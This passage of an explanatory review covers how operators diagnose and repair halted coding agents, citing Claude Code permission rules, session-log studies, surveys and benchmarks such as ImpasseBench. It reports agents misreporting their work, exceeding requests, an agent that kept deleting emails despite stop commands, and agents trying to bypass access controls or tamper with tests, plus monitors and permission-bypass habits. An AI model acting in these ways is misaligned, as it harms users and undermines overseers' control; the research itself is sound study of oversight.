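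OpenAI's Codex lets operators test such guesses with a command that runs any other command inside the sandbox, without the agent. If the operator tries to create an empty file this way and fails, but can create it from an ordinary terminal, the sandbox is the binding constraint. If both attempts fail, the file's ownership is a more likely cause. The test takes little effort, loosens no limits, and spares the operator from guessing.

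Codex can also log whether each tool decision came from the configuration or from the user, which is what the operator needs to know. But this logging is off by default, and turning it on after a halt won't explain that halt.

### Why a local allow rule can fail

For ordinary settings in Claude Code, an operator's local file overrides the project's file, which overrides the operator's general settings. Anthropic explains that permission rules work differently, because Claude Code merges the rules from every level. An operator who knows the override order will expect a local allow rule to lift a deny rule in the project's file, but the deny rule still applies. The pilots who tried to leave approach mode by pressing its button again made a similar mistake.

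A deny rule doesn't need a high rank to have this effect. Anthropic notes that one in the operator's general settings, the lowest level, blocks an allow rule in the project's file. The reason lies in the order in which Claude Code checks each tool call, which Anthropic sets out in six steps:

1. Hooks can refuse the call.
2. Deny rules refuse any call that matches them.
3. Ask rules send matching calls to a person or to the developer's program for approval.
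4. The permission mode can approve the call.
5. Allow rules approve any call that matches them.
6. The developer's program decides whatever is left.

A deny rule refuses a call at step 2. Skipping permission prompts takes effect at step 4 and an allow rule at step 5, so neither can let the call through. An operator who skips the prompts to get past a deny rule removes most of the other checks, but the deny rule still blocks the call.

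One exception is that a *mod*, an add-on that can take part in these decisions, can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. By default, this works only if the computer has no settings imposed by an organisation and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. So the same deny rule can be absolute on an office computer but not on the operator's own.

In other cases, the agent needs an allow rule. When an agent runs unattended in the default mode, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval if nothing is there to approve it. The operator sees a refusal and may search for a deny rule that does not exist. A narrow allow rule would fix the problem if the operator writes it correctly. For example, an allow rule for writing to a particular path has to begin with `Edit`, because one that begins with `Write` looks right but matches nothing.

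The allow rules in a project's file can also be inactive because nobody has confirmed that the folder is trustworthy. Claude Code asks for this confirmation only in interactive sessions, so an unattended run may ignore the allow rules and just print a warning. Deny rules apply whether or not anyone has confirmed the folder.

A deny rule can block a tool without leaving a refusal in the log. According to Anthropic, if the rule names a whole tool rather than particular uses of it, Claude Code removes the tool from the model's view, so the model never tries to use it. An operator who wonders why the agent never ran the tests might blame the prompt or the model, when the rule had left the agent no way to run commands.

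The operator can also cause a halt by answering "No" to a prompt. In the main conversation, "No" without a comment stops the turn. If the operator adds a comment, Claude receives it as the reason and continues working. Someone who rejects one command and walks away may come back to an idle agent and not realise that their own answer stopped it.

For most of these problems, the best place to start is Claude Code's `/permissions` command, which lists every rule and the file it comes from. In current versions, a change made there takes effect at the next tool call, so the operator can test a fix without restarting the task.

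### From symptom to repair

The repairs in this table apply only if the constraint should change, and each repair may uncover another constraint that the first one masked. Where the table lists a field, the operator also needs a program that displays it.

| Symptom | Possible binding constraint | What identifies it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer breaks off. | Output-token cap | `stop_reason` is `max_tokens` | Raise the cap |
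| The answer breaks off. | Context window | `stop_reason` is `model_context_window_exceeded` | Shorten the conversation |
| The agent goes quiet. | Limit on server tools | `stop_reason` is `pause_turn` | Send the response back unchanged |
| The agent goes quiet. | Claude considers its turn complete | `stop_reason` is `end_turn` and the response is empty | Stop inserting text after tool results; if that fails, send a new message |
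| The run ends after a tool request. | Turn cap | `subtype` is `error_max_turns` | Check whether the work is complete, then raise the cap if necessary |
| The run ends after a tool request. | Spending cap | `subtype` is `error_max_budget_usd` | Raise the cap |
| The result is a "success" but the work isn't done. | Refusal | `stop_reason` is `refusal` | Decide whether the refusal was right before changing the request or model |
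| The result is a "success" but the work isn't done. | API error | `is_error` is true and `terminal_reason` is `api_error` | Follow the error message and status code |
| The result is a "success" but the work isn't done. | Hook that blocked the prompt | Zero turns, and the text of the result | Change the prompt or the hook |
| A request fails without a response. | Account quota | Status 429, `rate_limit` | Wait or increase the quota |
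| A request fails without a response. | Server capacity | Status 529, `overloaded` | Retry later or switch models |
| Claude Code refuses a tool call. | Deny rule at any level | A matching rule in `/permissions` | Change that rule, not an allow rule |
| Claude Code refuses a tool call. | Nobody available to approve it | No matching deny rule, in an unattended run | Add a narrow allow rule |
| Claude never tries a tool. | Deny rule for the whole tool | The tool's name among the deny rules in `/permissions` | Remove or narrow the rule |
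| Codex can't write a file. | Sandbox | The write fails in the sandbox but works outside it | Add a writable root, or approve the command if the folder is protected |
| Codex can't write a file. | Operating-system permission | The write fails in both places | Change the file's ownership or permissions |

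## Session records and surveys of people correcting coding agents

Vendors' manuals explain which repair to use for each kind of halt, but only records of real sessions could show how often operators choose the right one. In 2026, researchers published several large studies of such records, along with surveys of developers who use coding agents. These studies and surveys measured how often people correct agents, what the agents had done wrong and why people stepped in. None measured how often a correction addressed the cause of the problem, so nobody knows how common mistargeted interventions are in everyday use.

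### How often people step in

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public code repositories whose developers had installed a tool that saves agent sessions alongside the code. The figures on interruptions come only from the sessions that used Claude Code, about 69% of the total. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. They pushed back after another 45.7%, usually by sending a correction, so they objected to about half of all turns.

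A language model decided which messages were pushback. On 100 human-labelled messages, it correctly separated pushback from ordinary messages 79% of the time. If it mislabels both kinds at the same rate, the true rate of pushback is nearer 43%. The definition of pushback matters more than the error rate, because it includes users who change their minds ("actually, let's do X instead") as well as users who report a failure. Many interruptions were not repairs either. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to present a finished plan, and the user redirected it before it had changed any code.

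Some sessions show a correction that failed. In one, the agent kept changing the wrong parameter of an animation although the user corrected it several times. In another, a user asked for an edit to a README file, and the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The repetition gave the agent no new information, but it might still have worked because agents vary so much between attempts. Baumann and colleagues classified the users' messages but did not record whether a correction addressed whatever had misled the agent.

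Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. But in Anthropic's own usage study, from February 2026, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it on the most complex tasks, according to a summary by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals. The two results may be compatible, because Anthropic's comparison applies to the hardest tasks, and Baumann and colleagues seem to have counted only questions that the agent asked through a dedicated tool.

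Anthropic also studied why people interrupt agents. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, a company blog post about the study, reports that people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, users thought the agent was stuck or slow. These cases are the study's closest evidence on how operators respond to a halt, but an agent waiting for a slow test can also look stuck.

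Experienced users interrupted more often than new ones and were about twice as likely to let the agent run without approving each action. These habits are probably connected, because someone who has turned approvals off can't stop an action by refusing it and has to interrupt instead. A rise in interruptions may therefore show only that people have changed how they supervise.

### What developers object to

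*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories to find out what people were objecting to. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from an early release of SWE-chat, so the two studies are not fully independent. The study defined misalignment as a breakdown that became visible because the developer pushed back. A language model extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass discarded those the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two reviewers checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

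An episode could belong to more than one category, so the shares in this table add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit instruction | 38% | It turned a minimal database change into a full migration. |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | Asked for pages of results, it built an endless scroll. |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | It declared a feature complete, and the feature failed on first use. |
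| Wrote faulty code | 18% | It added a test that expected the wrong year. |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | It blamed old settings for errors in the source files. |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | Asked why a slide was in landscape format, it changed the format. |
| Ran a malformed command | 3% | It used the syntax of a different command line. |

The most common cause was failing to follow a clear instruction (36%). In 27% of episodes, the log did not show the cause. The others were an ambiguous instruction (15%), acting before gathering enough information (11%), expanding the task (9%), losing earlier context (4%) and letting a default override an instruction (2%). These cause labels are less reliable than the episodes. Two researchers labelled the same 100 episodes and agreed on the cause in 65%, and the language model matched their final labels in 72%.

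No category covers a permission rule, a spending cap or an outage. Tang and colleagues' largest category, "developer constraint violation", covers instructions that the agent disobeyed, whereas a halt usually involves a limit that the agent could not get past. Developers have little reason to complain to an agent about reaching its spending cap, so many halts would never appear in the data.

One episode does show a repair aimed at the wrong cause. A developer's website would not build on Netlify, a hosting service, and the error messages listed specific source files. The agent replied that those files did not exist in the project and blamed outdated Netlify settings. This led the developer towards clearing the cache and creating placeholder files, and the next build failed with the same errors. The build log showed that the files contained code that triggered warnings, and that the build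 was set to treat warnings as errors. Clearing the cache did not affect the code or that setting, and changing either one would have let the build through.

Here the operator misunderstood the problem because the agent had misdiagnosed it. Misdiagnoses like this appear in 12% of episodes, but that figure counts only those a developer disputed. If a developer believes a wrong diagnosis, applies the useless repair and gives up, no episode is recorded because the developer never pushed back.

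The logs also provide little evidence of whether corrections worked, because only 1,504 episodes (9%) had a visible resolution. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, while the developer took over in 6% and the agent corrected itself in 3%. The 91% covers only episodes with a visible resolution, so it is not the success rate of pushback, which every episode in the data includes by definition. Most of the other episodes probably had some resolution that nobody mentioned, since people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success.

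Some causes may have survived the correction, though the evidence is weak. After a session with misalignment, the next session in the same repository also had misalignment 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without it. Malformed commands were especially persistent, as one would expect if the agent assumed the wrong command line in each new session. Tang and colleagues suggest that such problems recur until someone fixes their source. But a difficult project, or a developer who complains readily, would produce a similar pattern.

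### What developers say about stepping in

Surveys can cover motives that logs don't record. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers who currently use coding agents. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and suspected bots.

Of these developers, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Their most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. Asked when an agent should check in with them, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

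The 57% is consistent with an interruption rate of 4.5% because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of turns. A developer who interrupts one turn in 20 can truthfully say they intervene when needed. The reasons developers gave also broadly match the logs, where disobeyed instructions and misread requests are the two largest categories.

Developers in the survey also reported halts that the log studies had no category for. Thirty-nine per cent said they had hit usage limits before they could complete a task, 37% often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused, and 25% had lost progress when the context reset unexpectedly. Wu and colleagues did not report what developers changed in response or whether it helped. Restarting is a reasonable fix for a full context window, but it would not help an agent that stopped because a folder was read-only.

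Among developers who had intervened because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when an agent used more than expected, compared with 20% of other developers. A check-in would have helped the sqlparse operator because the agent would have paused with most of its budget left. But the operator would still have had to find the refused write, and many developers may not look for one. Only 20% of respondents said they log or audit what their agents do.

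### Permission requests that people misunderstood

When an agent asks for permission, the operator has to predict what a command will do before it runs. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about these decisions and then surveyed 115 others. Of those surveyed, 73% said they fully understood what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Nobody tested either group's understanding, so it is unclear whether the survey respondents knew more or overestimated what they knew, as many of Sarter and Woods's pilots seem to have done.

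The interviews contain three kinds of misunderstanding:

- **The action differed from what the person expected.** One interviewee approved a request and then watched the agent do something else.
- **The permission was wider than the task.** Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. The agent had stayed within its permissions, but the interviewee had thought of the access as part of the task.
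- **The refusal was narrower than the person intended.** The first interviewee also refused several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking but carried on working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

In the last case, the interviewee may have corrected the wrong thing, because a refusal blocks one action but leaves the agent's goal unchanged. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between forbidding an agent to read a password file and forbidding it to do anything that requires the password. An operator who wants the second restriction but only refuses a single request leaves the agent free to try again.

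These are individual accounts, and the study can't show how common such misunderstandings are. The researchers drafted a survey question about unexpected behaviour but removed it after testing because the answer options felt too restrictive.

Behavioural data suggest that people read permission requests less carefully than they believe. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness.

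In a better test, 1,053 paid testers did coding work while Anthropic's research vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than most developers because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic classifier. Still, the gap between 48% and 13.6% is large enough to suggest that self-reports are a poor guide to what people notice.

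In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. The figures do not distinguish between users' reasons. Some may have been trying to get a halted agent running again and removed a safeguard that had not stopped it, while others were probably just tired of prompts.

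### Attempts to stop or redirect an agent that failed

Public reports of harm contain clearer cases of failed interventions. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy from two public collections of AI incidents, which together hold 3,754 records. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot", and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no failure, or a failure that did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. They sorted the remaining 695 incidents into 12 overlapping categories.

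In 81 incidents, users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent. In 42, someone recognised the problem and tried to stop the agent or hand control to a person, but failed. For example, an Australian telecommunications company's bot kept mistakenly sending technicians to jobs while staff tried to stop it.

In the best-documented case, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting emails from the inbox of an alignment director at Meta. The user sent repeated stop commands from a phone, but the agent continued until the user reached a computer and ended the process. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Huang (2026) adds in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that the user had told the agent to suggest deletions and wait for approval, but its memory system dropped the instruction.

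Neither account explains why the stop commands failed. They may have waited in a queue while the agent finished its current turn, or the model may have received them and continued working. The first problem would require a way to interrupt a running turn, and the second a control that works regardless of the model's output. Ending the process stops the agent in either case.

Wang and colleagues found that the controls that worked usually came from outside the conversation, such as a second device or an administrator. But like the accident reports, these incidents are a selective sample, and the researchers warn that their counts do not measure prevalence. They checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study, which implies that they missed about 230. Many of the incidents also involve chatbots or voice assistants, whose users have different controls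 from users of coding agents.

### Why a correction rate is not a rate of mistargeting

The finding that users push back on half of all turns does not show that people often correct the wrong thing. If a user points out that the agent edited the wrong file, and the agent moves the change to the right one, the user's first correction addressed the cause. A high rate of such corrections suggests that agents make mistakes, or that people prefer to specify a task as they go.

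Correction rates also leave out many mistargeted interventions. An operator who doubles the spending cap and types "continue" has not objected to anything, so the SWE-chat classifier would probably label the message as ordinary progress. If the agent stopped because of a read-only folder, raising the cap does not fix the problem, and a count of pushback would not include the mistake.

Suppose users push back on 500 of 1,000 turns. The agent halts in 40 turns, and in ten of those the operator changes the wrong thing. The correction rate is 50%, and the mistargeting rate is 25% (10 of 40). The correction rate could still have been 50% if the operators had diagnosed every halt correctly.

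### How existing logs could measure it

Researchers could find the halts in a set of logs and record three things about each one to estimate how often interventions miss the constraint that stopped the agent. The sqlparse run shows what those three things are.

| What to code | Where to look | The sqlparse run |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the halt | Errors, refusals and limit messages before the operator stepped in | The operating system refused to save the file. |
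| Control that the operator changed | The operator's next message, and any change to settings, permissions or files | The operator doubled the spending cap. |
| Outcome | The agent's next attempt at the blocked action | The operating system refused again. |

Coders would compare the first two rows to decide whether the intervention was mistargeted. They should use the outcome only to check that judgement, because the agent can stay blocked after the right repair if another constraint was masked, or recover after the wrong one if an outage ends by itself. They should follow the log until the agent tries the blocked action again, because it may spend the whole next turn reading files.

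Whoever codes the cause of a halt should see only the log from before the intervention, to avoid hindsight bias. Operators who deliberately left a stop in place need their own category.

About 250 halts would be enough to estimate a rate of 20% to within five percentage points, provided they came from many different operators. If one session in 20 contained a usable halt, finding that many would take about 5,000 sessions, less than a third of SWE-chat. SWE-chat's logs include users' messages, tool calls and their results, so they should often show the cause of a halt and the outcome. The operator's change is harder to recover, because editing a settings file outside the session may leave no trace in the log.

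Unknown causes would widen the estimate considerably. Suppose the coders can't determine the cause of 67 of the 250 halts, the same proportion as in Tang and colleagues' episodes, and find 40 mistargeted interventions among the other 183. The rate would be 22% among the known cases but could be anywhere from 16% to 43% across all 250. The proportion of unknown causes might be smaller for halts, since a refused command usually produces an error message and a misread request does not.

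SWE-chat also misses sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent produced, because those sessions never reach the public repository. Runs that halted for good are likely to be among them. Companies that make agents are better placed to study these runs. In a later study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, and its figures on permission settings show that it can also count changes to those settings. Linking the changes to the session records could show which setting an operator changed after a halt and whether the agent then continued.

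## Experiments on agents that meet a blocker they cannot remove

Researchers who create a blocker themselves know from the start what caused the halt, which even complete session records would not always show. Chen and colleagues created such blockers in ImpasseBench, the benchmark that includes the read-only sqlparse folder. They chose 102 bug-repair tasks from ten Python projects and ran each with up to twelve different faults in the agent's environment.

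| Group | Faults | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barriers | Read-only file system; no space to write; unreadable source code; source code that the agent may not change; missing package; command service lost early | Try permitted repairs, then report what outside help it needs |
| Verification limits | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; command service lost after an edit | Save the fix and say that it is untested |
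| Temporary faults | A version-control command that fails once; a command service that fails twice | Try again and carry on |
| Task mismatch | The bug is already absent | Report that there is nothing to fix |

An agent does badly on the temporary faults if it gives up at the first error, and on the persistent barriers if it never gives up.

Eight models attempted the tasks with and without faults, once with basic tools and once with an added tool for asking a person for help, for a total of 19,371 runs. The basic tools let an agent stop honestly by marking its work as unverified and explaining why. Each run had a limit of 80 steps, which was enough for 98.5% of runs with a temporary fault or no fault to finish.

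### When an agent has seen enough

Chen and colleagues needed to know when an agent had enough evidence to recognise the blocker so that they could judge whether it stopped too early or too late. For each fault, they wrote a card, hidden from the agents, that listed this evidence. A program compared the card with every tool call and result.

For the sqlparse folder, the card requires two observations: a refused attempt to use the files, and either a listing showing that the administrator owns them or a refused attempt to change their permissions. In the run with basic tools, Gemini 3.5 Flash made the first observation at step 12 and the second at step 13. (An illustration in the paper puts this point at step 5, but the case records give step 13.) The agent then made 67 more tool calls and ran out of budget at step 80.

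Other faults need different evidence. Losing the command service counts as a blocker the agent cannot remove only after three failed calls in a row, because the temporary version of this fault clears after two errors. A missing package counts only after the agent has tried to install it and failed. These thresholds are sensible but somewhat arbitrary, and meeting one does not prove that no repair exists. A careful engineer might try one or two more fixes before asking for help.

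### The evidence-action gap

With basic tools, the agents collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs with a persistent barrier, after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls. They ended only 20.3% of these runs themselves within ten steps of having the evidence, and continued until they reached the limit in 34.0%. Chen and colleagues call this mismatch between what agents have seen and what they do next the *evidence-action gap*.

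The average combines very different results for individual models. Claude Haiku 4.5 exhausted its budget in 90% of these runs and Kimi K2.5 in 87%, while the two GPT-5.6 models never did. Programming skill doesn't explain the difference. Qwen3-Coder 30B, which solved the fewest tasks when nothing was wrong, almost never exhausted its budget either, because it tended to stop and mark its work as unverified.

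Some agents also made unsafe requests, such as attempts to get around access controls or tamper with the tests. Under persistent barriers, every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had sufficient evidence. The share of runs with at least one such request ranged from zero for both Qwen models to 18% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These figures include requests that the environment refused, so they don't measure damage.

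Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, found a similar gap outside programming. They tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version in which the agent should act and one in which it has a reason to hold back, such as a failed tool or conflicting records. When that reason emerged only during the task, the agent had already seen it in a tool result in 74% of the failures to hold back. In 17.8% of all runs that called for restraint, the agent withheld the action but did not say why, which leaves the operator with a correct halt and no explanation.

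In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents faulty tools and a budget of 20 steps. Of the runs with a permission denial, 78.1% ended in what they call honest failure. This doesn't show that the agents stopped promptly, because the category includes runs that produced no answer. An agent that retried until its budget ran out could count as an honest failure.

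Their study also shows that whether a person is needed to remove a blocker can depend on the agent. At first, the researchers prevented the agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction, success on the permission tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9% for DeepSeek-V4 but only from zero to 4.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. An operator who made the same change would therefore have helped DeepSeek-V4 far more than Llama-3.1-8B.

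### What an exhausted budget hides

The first refusal in the sqlparse run came 68 steps before the budget ran out, so an operator who reads only the end of the record will miss it. In every ImpasseBench run that used up its budget under a persistent barrier, the agent had already collected enough evidence of the real problem.

An exhausted budget is still a useful sign that a run was blocked, if the budget was generous. With basic tools, agents exhausted a generous budget in 33.5% of all runs with a persistent barrier, compared with 1.5% of runs with no fault. If one task in 20 had such a barrier and the rest had no fault, 54% of the exhausted budgets would come from blocked runs. An operator should then look for an earlier refusal before raising the limit. With a tight budget the sign is much weaker, because many runs with no fault would also hit the limit.

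Agents in other benchmarks also run out of budget for different reasons. *DevicesWorld* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that span several devices, sorts its budget-exhausted runs into three groups. In 44.6% the agent never got the information it needed, in 34.9% it could not complete the operation on the target device, and in 20.5% it failed to recover from an explicit error.

The cause can also lie in the harness. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent whose harness placed every click at three-quarters of the intended coordinates. The model chose accurate coordinates, but the clicks missed and it kept trying. On a set of 24 tasks, 67% of runs reached the step limit, and a higher limit would mostly have produced more misplaced clicks. With a corrected harness, only 4% of runs reached the limit, and the number of successes rose from eight to 20. The corrected harness included other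 changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to fixing the clicks.

The reason an agent stops may depend more on the model than on the problem it faces. In *RoboARC* (2026), agents solve physical puzzles with a robot. Astra, Sol and Argon used up their budget in 82% to 94% of their failed runs. Opus 5.5, DeepSeek and GLM did so in 1% to 14% of theirs and gave up in 54% to 86%. Their most common stated reason for giving up was that time was running out. Yet the five agents with timed steps got stuck on a single step about equally often, in 42% to 56% of their timed failures. An operator might give either kind of agent more time when the difficulty was one step of the puzzle.

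### More budget or a diagnosis

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, compared two ways an operator might help a failed agent. They gave five models 200 tasks with unreliable tools, such as services that time out or return data in an unexpected format. After a failure, ten extra rounds raised the success rate by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a brief explanation of what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, reached 52% with the extra rounds and 84% with the explanation.

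Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing a mistargeted intervention with a well-aimed one. But the researchers already knew the right diagnosis, whereas an operator has to find it. Every fault also left the agent some way to reach the answer by itself. A brief explanation would not make the sqlparse folder writable, though it might persuade the agent to stop trying.

Raising a budget works when the budget is the binding constraint. *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks, raised the cap on tool calls from five to ten, and the models succeeded more often. Raising it again to 15 made almost no difference, since by then something else was limiting them. When *Codoku* (2026) doubled the time, money and number of requests available to GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent solved only eight more of 54 programming puzzles.

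Raising an agent's budget may also help only if something else changes too. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent without written guidance about the project used 2.3 times as many tokens when its limit rose from 25 steps to 200, but its success rate did not improve. With one kind of guidance, the extra steps raised its success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. An operator who raised the limit without adding guidance would wrongly conclude that the number of steps did not matter.

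### A tool for asking for help

In the other half of their experiment, Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool that ends the run and sends a ticket to a person. The ticket describes the blocker, the evidence, what the agent has tried, the help it needs and when it could resume. The researchers also told the agents to use the tool for persistent problems they could not fix, so the results reflect the tool and the instruction together.

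Among pairs of runs in which both agents found enough evidence of a persistent barrier, the share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The average number of calls after the evidence fell from 38.9 to 17.5, and the share of runs with an unsafe request after the evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Agents reached the evidence just as quickly as before, so the change came from how they acted on it. The drop in unsafe requests is harder to interpret because a shorter run leaves fewer opportunities to make one.

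The effect varied widely between models. The table covers runs with a persistent barrier. Its last column gives the share of tickets that a language model judged to contain enough information for a person to act on.

| Model | Budget exhausted, basic tools | Budget exhausted, with the tool | Runs with a ticket | Tickets judged sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | 93.7% | 92.1% |
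| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% | 59.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0% | 19.7% | 86.9% |

The tool also led to some *premature handoffs*, in which an agent asks for help before it has enough evidence or has tried a reasonable repair. When the command service failed twice and then recovered, ten of 816 runs with the tool ended in a request for help, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi K2.5, and none of the ten agents submitted a fix. Such a request can lead to a mistargeted intervention, because the agent is asking a person to repair a service that is about to work again.

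In all ten cases, the file-editing tool failed first. Terra never handed off prematurely in the 87 runs where the shell failed first. In 14 other runs where the editor failed first, Terra and Kimi kept working. They produced a fix in all 14 and passed the tests in eight. The models may have treated a broken editor as more final than a failed command, but this is only a guess because the researchers did not assign the failures at random.

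### Asking too little and asking too much

Most ImpasseBench faults produce an error message. Agents seem to ask for help much less reliably when they lack information but nothing fails. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks and gave agents a tool for asking about them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to ask. On the software tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%, and no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps. An agent needs every missing piece to succeed, so a task can still fail after an operator answers one question correctly.

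Some agents have the opposite problem. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied small models that ask which item the user means when only one item fits. They selected models for this behavior, so their rates are weak evidence of how often agents in general do it. Their results on repairs are more relevant. Adding an instruction to the prompt, probably the first repair most operators would try, increased the simulated burden on the person supervising the agent.

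Three models also often repeated a question the user had already answered, because the harness had not shown the agent its own earlier question. Once the harness showed it, the problem disappeared. An operator who kept answering, however clearly, would not have fixed the cause.

### A monitor for agents that do not ask

Qwen3-Coder 30B sent a ticket in only a fifth of its runs with a persistent barrier. Chen and colleagues therefore added a monitor to the model's harness and tested it on 102 different repair tasks. The monitor receives the agent's actions and their results, but no information about which fault is present. Suppose an edit to a file fails, a listing shows that the administrator owns the file, and the agent tries and fails to change the file's permissions. The monitor then sends a reminder of these three facts, a prompt to consider what work is still possible, and a partly completed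 ticket, but doesn't stop the agent from continuing.

If the agent asked for help, a script removed the blocker and let it continue with its remaining steps. Across five persistent barriers, the monitor raised the share of runs where the agent asked for help from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share that ended in a completed repair from 7.6% to 21.8%.

Most of the improvement was in runs with permission problems. When the agent could not write to the source code, requests for help rose from 4 to 79 of 102 runs, and completed repairs rose from 2 to 43. When the agent lost the command service, requests barely changed, because the monitor sent no reminders for that fault. Repeated connection errors alone don't indicate whether an outage will last.

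After the script removed the blocker, the agent completed about half of the tasks, with or without the monitor. Its success rate on tasks with no fault was also about 50%. An operator who makes the right repair should therefore expect this agent to fail about half the time, so a failure after a repair does not necessarily mean the diagnosis was wrong.

Chen and colleagues also decided in advance to test whether the monitor did no harm on tasks without a fault, and the monitor did not pass. The agent solved 49.0% of these tasks with the monitor and 50.3% without it, and the data could not rule out a drop of more than ten percentage points. But the monitor sent no reminders in any of these runs, so the difference was probably due to chance.

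A monitor that waits for errors will miss problems that don't produce any. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that engages only after an error, and it did not act in 224 of the 324 runs in which the fault was designed to return incomplete data. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, trained small models to review each action before it runs and either allow it, redirect the agent or pause for a person. This raised task completion by up to 14% on one set of 50 tasks and up to 10% on another of 100. Reviewing actions in advance seems well suited to mistakes that surface only many steps later. It would probably help less with the sqlparse folder, where trying to save the file is a reasonable way to find the problem.

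### Whether a ticket leads to the right repair

Gemini 3.5 Flash used the escalation tool at step 43 to request write access to the sqlparse folder. The ticket identified the folder as read-only and owned by the administrator, and listed the failed attempt to change its permissions, so anyone who read it would have had no reason to double the spending cap.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 such tickets. It judged that 74.1% gave a person enough information to act immediately and that the rest needed some clarification. Of all the tickets, 99.7% named the blocker fully, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's own progress. An operator could therefore remove the right constraint and still not know whether the agent had left an edit half-finished.

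These ratings may be unreliable. Terra was one of the eight models in the experiment, and it rated its own tickets highest, although it did not know which model had written each one. Nobody has measured whether people would agree with its ratings. Terra also saw only the task and the ticket, so it could tell whether a ticket named a blocker clearly but not whether it named the true one, and agents sometimes give false reasons for halting.

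The completed repairs in the monitor experiment don't fill this gap, because no person had to choose what to change. The script always removed the fault the researchers had introduced, whatever the ticket said. Chen and colleagues also checked those requests against a stricter standard, requiring a supported diagnosis and a complete ticket that was faithful to the record. With the monitor, 108 of 217 requests met this standard. Without it, none of the 83 did, yet 39 of those runs still ended in a completed repair.

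## Experiments on finding the true cause of a failure or halt

When an ImpasseBench agent with a monitor asked for help, a script removed the blocker, so nobody had to decide what to change. Robotics researchers have studied how people make that decision. In their studies, a robot can't finish a task, a person gets an explanation or a request for help, and the researchers check whether the person finds the right fix. The researchers know which fixes are right because they designed the failures.

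### What people need to know to fix a robot

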